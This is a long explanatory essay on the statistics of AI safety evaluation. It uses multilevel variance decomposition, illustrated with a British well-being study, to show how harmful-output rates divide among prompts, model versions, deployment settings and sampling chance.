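# Dividing the variation in harmful AI outputs among prompts, models and deployment settings

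## How happiness surveys divide variation among people, households and areas

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, sometimes give harmful responses, such as working instructions for an attack or encouragement to a person at risk of self-harm. The rate of harmful responses differs between tests, and the reason may be the requests the testers sent, the model that answered them, or the setting in which the model ran. Each possibility calls for a different kind of testing. A short list of requests put to many models is enough if models differ greatly and requests hardly at all, but it will give misleading results, however many models are tested, if the requests make most of the difference.

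A *prompt* is the text given to a model for a response; rewordings of one request count as variants of the same prompt. A *model version* is either one fixed set of trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) or one dated release from a provider. The *deployment setting* is everything around the model in use: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions; the tools the model can call; the kind of user; and the *scaffold*, which is software that calls a model one or more times and passes text between the calls. A *judge* is the person, rule or model that labels a response harmful or not. The *harmful-output rate* is the share of responses that the judge labels harmful for a stated set of prompts, models and settings.

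Statisticians can use *multilevel models* to estimate how much of the variation in harmful-output rates comes from prompts, model versions and deployment settings. Education researchers use these models to separate differences among pupils in the same school from differences between schools, and geographers have applied them to happiness. In *Happy people or happy places?*, Ballas and Tranmer (2012) used them to estimate how much of the variation in British people's well-being lies between areas, between households in the same area and between members of the same household. Their study is simple, and most of its steps have a counterpart in the testing of language models.

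### The random-intercept model

Variance is the usual measure of how much a set of scores varies. It is the average of the squared distances between the scores and their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the scores. But variance, unlike standard deviation, can be divided into shares, because when a score is the sum of independent parts, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the whole.

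The simplest multilevel model of well-being writes each person's score as a sum of four terms:

score = overall mean + district effect + household effect + individual remainder

The overall mean is one number for the whole country. The district effect raises or lowers the score of everybody in a district by the same amount, and the household effect does the same for everybody in a household. The individual remainder is the part of a person's score that is left over. Suppose the overall mean is 25 points, a district lies half a point below it, and one household in that district lies 2 points above the district's level. A member of that household with a remainder of −3.5 has a score of 25 − 0.5 + 2 − 3.5 = 23.

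Statisticians call this a *random-intercept model*. The intercept is the baseline for a person's score, and here it varies by district and by household. The model is called "random" because it treats the household effects as draws from a single distribution centred on zero, and the district effects as draws from another. The analyst then mainly estimates how wide each distribution is, rather than a separate number for every household. With about two adults in each household, those thousands of separate estimates would all be imprecise.

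The variance of each distribution is a *variance component*, the part of the total variance due to one factor in the model. The district effects, household effects and individual remainders are assumed to be independent of one another, so the three components add up to the total. A component divided by the total is a *variance share*.

Researchers can't observe a household effect directly, but they can estimate how widely such effects vary by comparing pairs of people. Two adults in one household share the same district and household effects, so their scores differ only by their individual remainders, and the average squared difference is twice the individual component. Two people from different households in one district also differ in their household effects, so their average squared difference is twice the sum of the individual and household components. For two people from different districts,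 it is twice the total variance. Half the first figure is therefore the individual component, half the increase from the first to the second is the household component, and half the increase from the second to the third is the district component. Statistical software uses the same contrasts in a more efficient calculation that allows for households and districts of unequal size.

The same comparison shows why a variance share is also a correlation. For pairs of people who share only a district, the covariance of their scores is the average product of the two scores' differences from the overall mean. Products of independent terms, such as one person's remainder and the other's household effect, average to zero. Only the district effect appears in both scores, and its product with itself averages to the district component. Dividing this covariance by the total variance gives the correlation,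 which equals the district's variance share.

This quantity is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC: the expected correlation between two observations from the same group. It equals the between-group share only when the data are *nested*, meaning that each unit of one factor occurs within only one unit of another, as a household lies in one district. Prompts and models are not nested, since one prompt can go to every model. With three levels, two members of one household also share a district, so their correlation is the sum of the household and district shares.

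### The British shares

Ballas and Tranmer combined the British Household Panel Survey with census data. The survey began in 1991 with more than 5,000 households and about 10,000 individual interviews, and *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2018) notes that its interviewers spoke to every adult in a household. Interviewing every adult matters more here than the sample size, because a survey with one respondent per household contains no pairs of people who live together, so no statistical method could separate household effects from the remaining differences among individuals. Ballas and Tranmer explain in their notes that the districts are local authority areas as they stood in 1991, and that authorities with fewer than 120,000 residents are combined with others until the total reaches that number.

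The well-being score comes from the General Health Questionnaire (GHQ), a set of twelve questions that researchers use to screen for anxiety and depression. Ballas lists all twelve in *The geography of happiness and well-being*, a lecture on this research. They ask whether the respondent has recently lost much sleep over worry, felt constantly under strain, felt capable of making decisions, and so on. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, so the total ranges from 0 to 36. Ballas and Tranmer also used the last question, whether the respondent has recently been "feeling reasonably happy all things considered", as a separate measure of happiness.

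The first model they fitted, called the null model, contains only the terms described above, with no information about age, health or income. *Exploring Geographies of Happiness and Well-Being* (Ballas, 2009) reports that, for the twelve-question score, 1% of the variance in this model lay between districts, 14% between households and 85% at the level of the individual. The correlations can be calculated directly from these percentages. The last column below shows the average squared difference between two people when the total variance is set to 100.

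| What two people share | Expected correlation | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (different districts) | 0 | 200 |
| A district only | 0.01 | 198 |
| A household, and so a district | 0.01 + 0.14 = 0.15 | 170 |

Variance shares are easy to misread because they are in squared units. The household share of 14% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.37 times that of the scores as a whole, and the district share of 1% to a standard deviation of 0.10 times. So people in a district one standard deviation above the average score higher by about a tenth of the overall standard deviation, which is small but larger than the 1% share may suggest. A correlation of 0.15 between two adults who live together is weaker than it may sound, because the typical gap between their scores is only about 8% smaller than the gap between two strangers from opposite ends of the country (the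 square root of 170/200 is 0.92).

A second analysis found much the same pattern. Weich, Holt and colleagues (2003), in *Geographic variation in the prevalence of common mental disorders in Britain*, analysed GHQ scores from a 1991 national survey of 8,979 adults aged 16 to 74. They found that 14.4% of the variance was between households (95% confidence interval 11.4% to 17.5%) and less than 1% was between areas. In the first year of the British Household Panel Survey, 8,980 people in that age range completed the questionnaire, one more than Weich and colleagues analysed. The two teams therefore almost certainly used the same interviews, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than if they had used separate surveys. But the second analysis used much smaller areas than the districts, dividing the sample among 642 electoral wards that average about 2,400 addresses each. The wards showed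 no more variation than the districts, so the low variation between districts is not just a result of each district mixing good neighbourhoods with bad ones.

Ballas gives percentages only for the twelve-question score, not for the single happiness question. According to the article's abstract, variation between households and areas appears "especially for the measure of well-being", which implies smaller shares for happiness. A shorter measure would be expected to give smaller shares even if households and districts affected happiness just as strongly, because one question with four possible answers is less precise than twelve, and the extra error arises separately for each respondent. Suppose, for illustration, that switching to one question added as much error variance as there was total variance before. The household and district components would stay the same size while the total doubled,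 so the added error alone would reduce their shares to 7% and 0.5% and raise the individual share to 92.5%.

The questionnaire also asks respondents whether they have felt happy, or under strain, more or less than usual. A person who has been unhappy for years can truthfully answer "same as usual". If people in one district were always slightly less happy than people elsewhere, the scores would miss much of that difference. The 1% district share is therefore better read as describing recent changes in mood than lasting contentment. The World Database of Happiness, a catalogue of research in the field, lists the article by Ballas and Tranmer but excludes it from its archive of findings, with the comment "no valid measure of happiness used". This is a harsh criticism of the measure, but it does not affect how the shares were calculated.

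### What the individual share contains

Ballas attributes the 85% to "individual level characteristics", but the model does not show that this share comes from stable features of people, such as temperament or health, as the phrase suggests. The 85% covers all differences between members of the same household on the day of the interview. These include lasting differences, but also the effects of a bad week at work or a box ticked by mistake. Because the analysis uses only one interview per person, all from 1991, these sources cannot be separated without repeated measurements of the same people.

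Measurement error in the narrow sense, the inconsistency of answers given at one sitting, seems to be modest. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) splits the twelve questions into two halves of six and finds a correlation of 0.86 between them. The full questionnaire is more reliable than either half because errors average out over more questions. The standard correction for length, 2r/(1 + r), turns 0.86 into an estimated reliability of 0.92 for the full score, so about 8% of its variance is error of this kind.

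Passing mood affects both halves of a questionnaire alike, so comparing the halves counts it as signal, and only a second interview can reveal it. Members of the panel survey who completed the GHQ in each of the first two years had scores with an intraclass correlation of just 0.44. So about 44% of the variance in a single year's scores reflects differences that were still there a year later, about 8% is inconsistency in the answers, and the other 48% or so reflects differences that were real at the time but gone within the year.

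On these figures, stable personal characteristics account for roughly 30% to 45% of the variance, not 85%. If household and district effects last from one year to the next, they make up 15 of the 44 lasting units, which leaves 29 for lasting differences between people who live together. If household effects are short-lived, as the shock of a bereavement might be, the figure could be as high as 44. The calculation is rough because it combines results from different analyses, but no plausible adjustment would raise the figure to 85.

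Testers of language models face the same difficulty when they collect only one response to each prompt. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may draw a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A single response doesn't let testers separate this randomness, or the judge's errors, from lasting differences between prompts. A report that "most of the variation lies in the prompts" may therefore largely describe chance. Unlike survey researchers, testers can easily fix this by sending the same prompt again.

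### Composition and context

Even a correct district share does not explain why districts differ. The difference may be due to *composition*, meaning that some districts have more happy people, who would be just as happy elsewhere. It may also be due to *context*, meaning that something about the place itself makes its residents happier or less happy. *The geography of happiness*, a handbook chapter by Ballas and Dorling, lists possible contextual influences, including climate, inequality and neighbours' earnings. It cites an American study which found that people whose neighbours earn more report lower well-being on average.

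Districts can differ in average well-being because of who lives in them, even if the places themselves have no effect. In Ballas and Tranmer's estimates, people in poor health score 0.963 points lower on the study's well-being scale than otherwise similar people in excellent health. If two districts differ only in that ten of every hundred residents in the second have poor health while their counterparts in the first have excellent health, the second district's average will be about 0.1 points lower. A null model will count this difference as a district effect because it doesn't include health.

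The usual way to separate the two is to add explanatory variables and see what remains of the district effects. Ballas and Tranmer added variables including age, sex, income, health, employment, housing and household type. These clearly improved the model, since the standard measure of misfit fell by 624 with 40 additional parameters, whereas useless variables would have lowered it by about 40.

For each version of the model, they also estimated the effect of each of the 162 districts, with an uncertainty interval. In the null model, four intervals excluded zero. Wycombe, west of London, was above the national average, and the other three districts were below it. After they added the explanatory variables, every interval included zero. Ballas concludes that these variables can account for all of the original differences.

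The intervals extend 1.4 standard deviations to either side of the estimate, a width suited to comparing two districts with each other. Two equally uncertain estimates differ significantly at the 5% level when the gap between them exceeds 1.96 times the square root of 2, or about 2.8 standard deviations, which is when their intervals stop overlapping. Ballas treats an interval that excludes zero as significant at the same level, but comparing a district with the national average requires an interval of 1.96 standard deviations to either side, so these are too narrow. By the usual standard, at most four districts could have stood out from the average.

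The remaining districts could still have differed from one another, however. Around 10,000 interviews in 162 districts come to some 60 people per district, living in about 30 households. If the standard deviation of all scores is 1, the average of such a sample has a standard error of roughly 0.13, which is larger than the standard deviation of the district effects themselves, at only 0.10. A model can therefore show fairly reliably that districts vary a little, without showing which ones are high or low. This makes rankings based on such estimates unreliable. *Happy places or happy people?* (2008), the working-paper version of the study, ranks Wycombe first before the explanatory variables are added and Newcastle upon Tyne first afterwards. Bracknell Forest and Slough had the lowest estimates in 1991, but when Ballas repeated the null analysis with interviews from 2003, the valleys of South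 Wales had the lowest.

The adjustment may also separate composition from context less cleanly than the conclusion implies. Some of the explanatory variables may be consequences of place. If a district has few jobs and bad air, more of its residents will be unemployed and ill, and a model that holds employment and health constant removes that part of the district's influence along with the composition. The article's fullest set of variables also includes characteristics of the areas themselves. If adding those makes a difference between areas disappear, the difference is a contextual effect whose source has been identified. Other variables are hard to classify as composition or context. People who had lived at their address for more than five years scored 0.12 points higher than recent arrivals. Length of residence is a fact about a person, but Ballas and Dorling suggest that it may reflect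 the friends and support a person has nearby, which are partly a property of the place.

Not every study finds that other factors explain area differences. *Mental health inequalities in Wales, UK* reports that residents of more deprived areas had higher scores on an index of mental health, and concludes that regional deprivation partly explains the differences within Wales. By contrast, Weich and colleagues found that their already tiny ward share shrank further, and lost statistical significance, once they adjusted for residents' characteristics. Their household share stayed significant after a similar adjustment, but they could not determine from the survey whether that reflects the shared life of a household or the tendency of similar people to move in together.

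The same ambiguity arises when someone compares harmful-output rates from services in actual use. Suppose that 2% of responses are harmful in a customer-service chatbot and 6% in a general assistant built on the same model version. The difference could be a context effect, if the assistant's system prompt and tools make the model less careful. It could also be a composition effect, if the assistant's users send riskier requests, in which case the same requests would produce similar harm in the chatbot. Testers can distinguish these explanations more easily than geographers can. Nobody can assign the residents of Wycombe to live in Wakefield, but anyone with access to both services can send the same prompts to each and compare the results without statistical adjustment.

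A random-intercept model can miss an effect of place that does not raise or lower everybody's well-being in a district by the same amount. In the British data, unemployed people reported much lower well-being than people in work, but the difference was smaller where unemployment was common. Ballas, following earlier research, writes that unemployment "hurts less when there are more unemployed people around". Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. High local unemployment may make being out of work less distressing and make people with jobs more anxious about keeping them. The two effects can cancel in the district's average, and a model that allows only the baseline to vary will then estimate a district share close to zero.

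## Variation in yes-or-no outcomes: single responses, rates and log-odds

A judge's label has only two possible values, so the rate of harmful responses determines how much single responses vary. If a prompt draws harmful responses at a rate p, the variance of single responses to it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. In the model for well-being, by contrast, the spread of the individual remainders is a separate quantity that researchers estimate from the data.

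There is more than one reasonable way to compare this chance variation with the differences between prompts, so "the share of the variance due to prompts" has several correct values for the same prompts and model. In the example below, the shares are 25%, 55% and 87%. The model version and deployment setting are fixed, so the only variation comes from the prompts and from chance in the responses.

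### The logistic random-intercept model

Statisticians usually model yes-or-no outcomes through the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 1.8% has log-odds of −4, and a rate of 0.03% has log-odds of −8. Rates stop at 0 and 1 but log-odds have no limits, so a model can add effects to them without ever predicting an impossible rate. The *logistic random-intercept model* looks like the model for well-being without the final remainder:

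log-odds of a harmful response = overall mean + prompt effect

The prompt effects are draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation s. Each response is then harmful or not at random, with the probability that the log-odds imply.

Suppose that log-odds across prompts have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation, s, of 2. The median prompt then has a harmful-output rate of 1.8%. A prompt one standard deviation above it has log-odds of −2 and a rate of 11.9%, and a prompt one standard deviation below has a rate of 0.25%. Because the rate rises by ten percentage points in one direction and falls by less than two in the other, the mean rate is much higher than the median. Numerical integration over the whole bell curve gives a mean of 6.8%. The riskiest tenth of prompts produce 57% of all harmful responses.

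### Three shares for the same prompts

One way to compare prompts with chance is to imagine a hidden continuous score behind each label. The score is the prompt's log-odds plus a random error, and the response is harmful whenever the score is above zero. If the errors follow the standard logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has slightly heavier tails, the probability of a score above zero is exactly the rate in the logistic model. That distribution has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so the prompt share on this *latent scale* is

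s² / (s² + π²/3)

In the example, this is 4/7.29, or 55%. *Partitioning variation in multilevel models* (Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash, 2002) gives the formula as one of four ways to calculate a variance share for yes-or-no data, and refers to a 1999 textbook by Snijders and Bosker for further discussion.

The alternative is to work with the labels themselves, scoring a harmful response as 1 and any other as 0. If m is the mean rate, the total variance of the labels is m(1 − m), and the part that lies between prompts is the variance of their rates. The share on the *probability scale* is therefore

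Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

The rates in the example have a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points, so their variance is 0.0159. Dividing this by 0.068 × 0.932, or about 0.063, gives 25%, which is also the intraclass correlation between the labels of two responses to the same prompt. A response to a randomly chosen prompt is harmful 6.8% of the time, but if one response to a prompt was harmful, the next response to it is harmful 30% of the time.

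Testers often analyse the observed rate for each prompt over several responses, rather than hidden scores or single labels. Averaging leaves the variance between prompts unchanged and divides the chance variance by the number of responses. In the example, the chance variance is 0.0472 for a single response and 0.0024 for a rate over 20 responses, which raises the prompt share to 87%. As the number of responses per prompt grows, the prompt share approaches 100%, even if the prompts differ only slightly.

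| What the tester analyses | Prompt variance / total | Prompt share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score behind each label | 4 / 7.29 | 55% | How widely do prompts differ in log-odds, compared with a fixed amount of chance? |
| Label of a single response | 0.0159 / 0.0631 | 25% | How well does one response predict another to the same prompt? |
| Rate over 20 responses | 0.0159 / 0.0183 | 87% | How much of the difference among measured rates is real rather than luck? |

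Two teams could report that prompts explain 25% and 87% of the variance and both be right about the same data.

The latent and single-response shares are close when rates are near 50% and groups differ little. Goldstein and colleagues illustrate this with data on 800 people who said whether they favoured the Conservatives in the 1983 British election. The share of variation between groups of voters is 4.1% on the latent scale and 3.4% on the probability scale. But for people with left-wing attitudes, whose predicted probability of voting Conservative was 7.6%, the probability-scale share falls to 1.1%.

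Harmful outputs are usually rarer than that. Suppose safety training lowers the log-odds of a harmful output by 4 for every prompt in the running example. The mean rate drops from 6.8% to 0.23%. The latent share stays at 55%, because the prompts differ in log-odds as much as before. But the single-response share drops from 25% to about 5%. A safer model can therefore appear to depend less on the prompt only because its harmful outputs are rarer.

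The same effect complicates a result about agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports intraclass correlations between 0.304 and 0.774 for two agents run 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool-use tasks. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. The paper classifies values below 0.5 as poor reliability, and a single attempt at one of these questions does reveal little. But rare success lowers the correlation even if an agent is no more erratic, and averages over 64 attempts separate the questions well, with about 97% of the variation in those averages coming from differences between questions. GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time on the same questions and had a correlation of 0.629, but some of that increase probably reflects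 its higher success rate rather than greater consistency.

The latent share avoids this dependence on the mean, but it relies on the figure 3.29, which is the variance of an assumed error distribution and can't be estimated from the data. Goldstein and colleagues consider the approach reasonable when a label comes from cutting a continuous scale in two, as with a pass mark, and less justified for truly discrete outcomes such as voting or death. Harm labels can be of either kind, since some judges grade each response and apply a threshold, while others answer yes or no.

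Using the wrong share can misstate how informative a sample is. In medical trials that randomise whole general practices, researchers multiply the sample size by a *design effect* of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of patients per practice and ρ is the correlation between patients in the same practice. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, warn that some software reports the latent share after a logistic regression, and that researchers should not use it in this formula. The same formula applies to 20 responses to each of 100 prompts. With the single-response share from the running example, the design effect is 5.8, so the 2,000 responses are as informative about the mean rate as 345 responses to separate prompts. The latent share would give a design effect of 11.4 and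 an equivalent of 175 responses, about half the correct number.

### What repeated responses remove from a benchmark score

A benchmark score is usually an average over n prompts with k responses to each. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, divide the variance of this average into a within-prompt and a between-prompt part:

variance of the score = (m − m² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance of the prompts' rates, Var(p) above. The first term is the within-prompt part, which comes from chance in the responses and shrinks as k grows. The second is the between-prompt part, which comes from the choice of prompts and does not depend on k. For 100 prompts from the running example, the standard error of the mean rate is 2.5 percentage points with one response each and 1.4 points with 20. Unlimited responses would only reduce it to 1.3 points, so the number of repeats worth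 collecting depends on the relative sizes of the two parts.

Zhang and colleagues collected 50 responses per prompt from four open-weight models on four ability benchmarks. Their reported standard errors imply that, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, prompts account for roughly a third of the single-response variance on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and just under 60% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. These figures describe correct answers rather than harmful ones, but they show that the share of single-response variance due to prompts can vary widely between benchmarks, even for one model.

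Comparing the total scores from a few complete runs is an inefficient way to estimate within-prompt variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs. In it, an estimate from the five totals has about 500 times the variance of one that measures the spread of answers to each question and then averages over the questions.

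Testers can also remove most of the chance variation with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. But greedy and sampled responses can have different average scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.5% on IFEval with greedy decoding and 71.1% with sampling, while on MuSR it scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and 29.0% with sampling. Greedy tests therefore give precise results, but only for greedy decoding, which users may never encounter.

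Between these extremes, testers can adjust the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of text is. The total variance of yes-or-no labels is m(1 − m), where m is the mean rate, so it changes only if the mean does. If lowering the temperature moves each prompt's rate towards 0 or 1 without changing the mean, the within-prompt variance falls and the between-prompt variance rises by the same amount. Wang found a similar pattern when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the variance came from chance in the responses at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. The share of variance due to prompts is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the temperature.

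Responses to harmful requests also depend on temperature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label changed between seeds for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of those changes were only between refusal and partial help. The changes at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy, probably come from hardware rounding differences and inconsistent judging.

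Larsen's results also raise doubts about the normal distribution assumed in the logistic model. For most prompts, every response received the same label across all four temperatures. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share the most common label. Unstable prompts were concentrated in certain subjects, with 89.3% of the 112 requests related to copyright being unstable and none of the 15 about self-harm. This looks more like a mixture of several kinds of prompt, each with its own typical rate, than like draws from a single normal distribution, and a single value of s would hide those differences.

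### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose that a new system prompt triples the odds of a harmful response to every request. This adds about 1.1 to the log-odds for each request, so the request and the system prompt do not interact on that scale. But the harmful-response rate rises from 1% to 2.9% for one request and from 30% to 56% for another. These increases are 1.9 and 26 percentage points, so a model fitted to rates will show a large interaction. Conversely, adding two percentage points to every rate produces no interaction on the probability scale but does produce one on the log-odds scale, because it multiplies the odds by 3.1 for a request at 1% and by only 1.1 for a request at 30%.

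The direction of an interaction can even depend on whether effects are measured in log-odds or percentage points. *Issues With Interactions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) gives a simulated example of a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. The programme lowered the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among workers on site. The reduction was larger for remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59) but larger for workers on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4).

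Rohrer and Arslan trace the problem to a 1978 paper by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. They argue that the scale should depend on the decision at hand. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at probabilities. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to know how many more harmful responses a new system prompt will cause needs rates for the mix of requests that users actually send. Log-odds are more useful for predicting how the same change will affect requests with much lower rates of harmful responses, provided that effects add on that scale.

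Some interactions appear whether outcomes are analyzed as rates or log-odds. If a system prompt makes responses safer for some requests and more dangerous for others, changing the scale cannot remove the reversal, because a higher rate always means higher log-odds. An interaction share that consists mostly of such reversals is more informative about the systems than one that arises because some rates are close to zero.

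### When a few prompts or rare responses carry the risk

A model that answers a request safely once may still answer it harmfully on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave five open-weight models with safety training 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Each model produced one greedy response and 10,000 sampled responses at temperature 1 per query. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

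| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages are shares of queries, not responses, so the rise from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that 74% of its responses were harmful. A query with a harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts. In the running example, where the mean rate stays at 6.8%, the proportion of prompts with at least one harmful response would be 6.8% after one attempt, 41% after 20 and over 99% after 10,000.

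The number of samples per query can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples per query it responded harmfully to more.

Making so many attempts per query also magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe response in 10,000 would, on average, flag at least one response to 63% of queries even if the model were perfectly safe. Errors seem to have been rarer than this, because only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's queries had any flagged response, which is consistent with at most about 2 false alarms per 100,000 responses. Unless the judge wrongly flags the other models' refusals more often, false alarms cannot explain most of the 74.0%.

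Sampling 10,000 responses per query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed an estimate that needs fewer responses, based on *importance sampling*. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A harmful response that is 200 times as probable under the copy counts as 1/200 of a harmful response. This method matches the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but it requires access to the model's weights.

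With this method they examined 309 queries, each with 25 rewordings that another model wrote without any attempt to provoke harm. The estimated rates often differed between wordings by several orders of magnitude. For one query, the rate for Phi-4 was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. The gap is more than 12 in log-odds, or six times the standard deviation between prompts in the running example. This case is extreme because it compares the original with the worst of 25 alternatives, but it means that the average rate for a request can depend mainly on one or two wordings, which a test with a single wording will probably miss.

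The prompt share of variance can be close to zero even when harm is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 prompts have a harmful-output rate of one in a million and the other ten have a rate of one in a thousand. Those ten prompts produce 91% of the harmful responses, yet the prompt share for single responses is only 0.09%. When harm is rare, nearly all the variance in the labels comes from chance differences between responses to the same prompt, even if only a few prompts can produce harm. The single-response share cannot exceed the highest rate of any prompt in the set, so if no prompt has a rate above 1%, prompts account for at most 1% of the variance, however unevenly the risk is distributed.

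The latent share reflects thousandfold differences between small rates, but it assumes that the bell curve holds in the extreme tail, where a test has little data. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption. They estimated the probability of harmful output for each query in samples of 100 to 1,000, then used these estimates to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. A normal curve fitted to all the probabilities, after a transformation, underestimated the highest probability in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for a line fitted only to the ten highest values. Forecasts from the second method were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

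In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful text as a stand-in for all harmful responses. Angell and colleagues instead used their estimates of the full harmful-output rate. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than forecasting for new requests, because a random split of the rewordings puts versions of the same request in both groups.

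Jones and colleagues distinguish the worst query's risk from the *aggregate risk*, which is the probability of at least one harmful response when a model answers each of n queries once. If the queries are independent draws from a large population with mean rate m, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, which does not depend on how the variance divides. In the example with ten riskier prompts, the mean rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 requests drawn at random from all the prompts in that example, the probability of at least one harmful response is 67%, even though differences among prompts account for less than a thousandth of the variance.

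## Nested and crossed factors: where the comparison with households and areas fails

Each adult in the British survey lives in one household, and each household lies in one district, so the data have an order from small units to large ones. Tests of language models usually have no such order, because a tester can send the same prompt to every model and run every model in every deployment setting. There is then no more reason to nest prompts within models than models within prompts. The variance components of the household model still apply to this arrangement, but its single correlation for each level does not.

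### Which factors are nested

Two factors are *crossed*, rather than nested like households in districts, when units of each occur with several units of the other. They are *fully crossed* when every possible combination occurs. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (Habermann, Radev and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which two grouping factors are crossed whenever neither is nested in the other. In one of its examples, several annotators outline skin lesions in a set of images, and the two factors are crossed because neither images nor annotators belong to the other.

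The structure of a dataset is visible in a grid with a row for each prompt, a column for each model and a mark for each combination that occurs. If every row has marks in only one column, the prompts are nested in the models. If the rows have marks in several columns and the columns have marks in several rows, the two factors are crossed.

A test of language models usually contains both nested and crossed factors. In the table below, a *cell* is one combination of prompt, model version and deployment setting.

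| Factors | Structure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responses and cells | Nested | Each response comes from one run of one cell |
| Rewordings and requests | Nested | Each rewording expresses one request |
| Retrained copies and base models | Nested | Each copy starts from one base model |
| Prompts, models and settings in a laboratory test | Crossed | The tester can run every combination |
| Prompts and settings in real traffic | Partly nested | Users choose a service to suit their request |

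Numbering can make nested units look crossed. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, describes repeated queries as crossed with prompts. This is right if the query number identifies something the prompts share, such as the day the queries were sent. If the number only records the order of the runs, the seventh run of one prompt has nothing in common with the seventh run of another, and the runs are nested in cells.

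Testers can also turn a nested factor into a crossed one by replacing rewordings, each of which belongs to one request, with fixed templates that they wrap around every request. Some designs mix the two structures on purpose. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which compares human and AI raters of student writing, each writing prompt belongs to one of two task types, while the raters are crossed with the task types.

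Real traffic is harder to classify as nested or crossed. A medical service receives mostly medical questions and a coding assistant mostly requests about code, but a few requests reach both. If the medical service has the higher rate of harmful outputs, the cause may be its setting or the questions it receives, so context and composition are confounded, as they were for the British districts. If each service also runs on a different model version, the version is a third possible cause.

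### The crossed model and its correlations

Suppose that a judge grades the harmfulness of each response on a continuous scale. The full model for a laboratory test with three crossed factors has a mean and eight other terms:

score = overall mean
+ prompt + model + setting
+ (prompt × model) + (prompt × setting) + (model × setting)
+ (prompt × model × setting)
+ response noise

The terms in the second line are *main effects*. The prompt effect, for example, is how far a prompt's average across all models and settings lies above or below the overall mean. The third line holds the two-way interactions. A prompt × model effect arises if one developer has trained its model heavily to refuse requests about weapons and another has not. A prompt × setting effect arises if a request to delete files is dangerous only when the model has tools. A model × setting effect arises if a role-play system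 prompt weakens one model's refusals more than the others'. The three-way interaction covers what remains, such as a request that produces harmful output from only one model and only under one system prompt. For yes-or-no labels, the mean and the seven effects add up to the cell's log-odds, and chance in the label replaces the noise term.

If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, as in the household model. The components below are invented for illustration and add up to 10, which makes them easy to convert to shares.

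| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | 40% |
| Model | 1 | 10% |
| Setting | 0.5 | 5% |
| Prompt × model | 2 | 20% |
| Prompt × setting | 0.5 | 5% |
| Model × setting | 0.5 | 5% |
| Prompt × model × setting | 0.5 | 5% |
| Response noise | 1 | 10% |

The covariance of two scores is the sum of the variance components for the terms that appear in both. A main effect or interaction appears in both scores when the two responses share every factor in it. Dividing the covariance by the total variance of 10 gives the correlation.

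| What two responses share | Components in common | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 4 | 0.40 |
| Model only | 1 | 0.10 |
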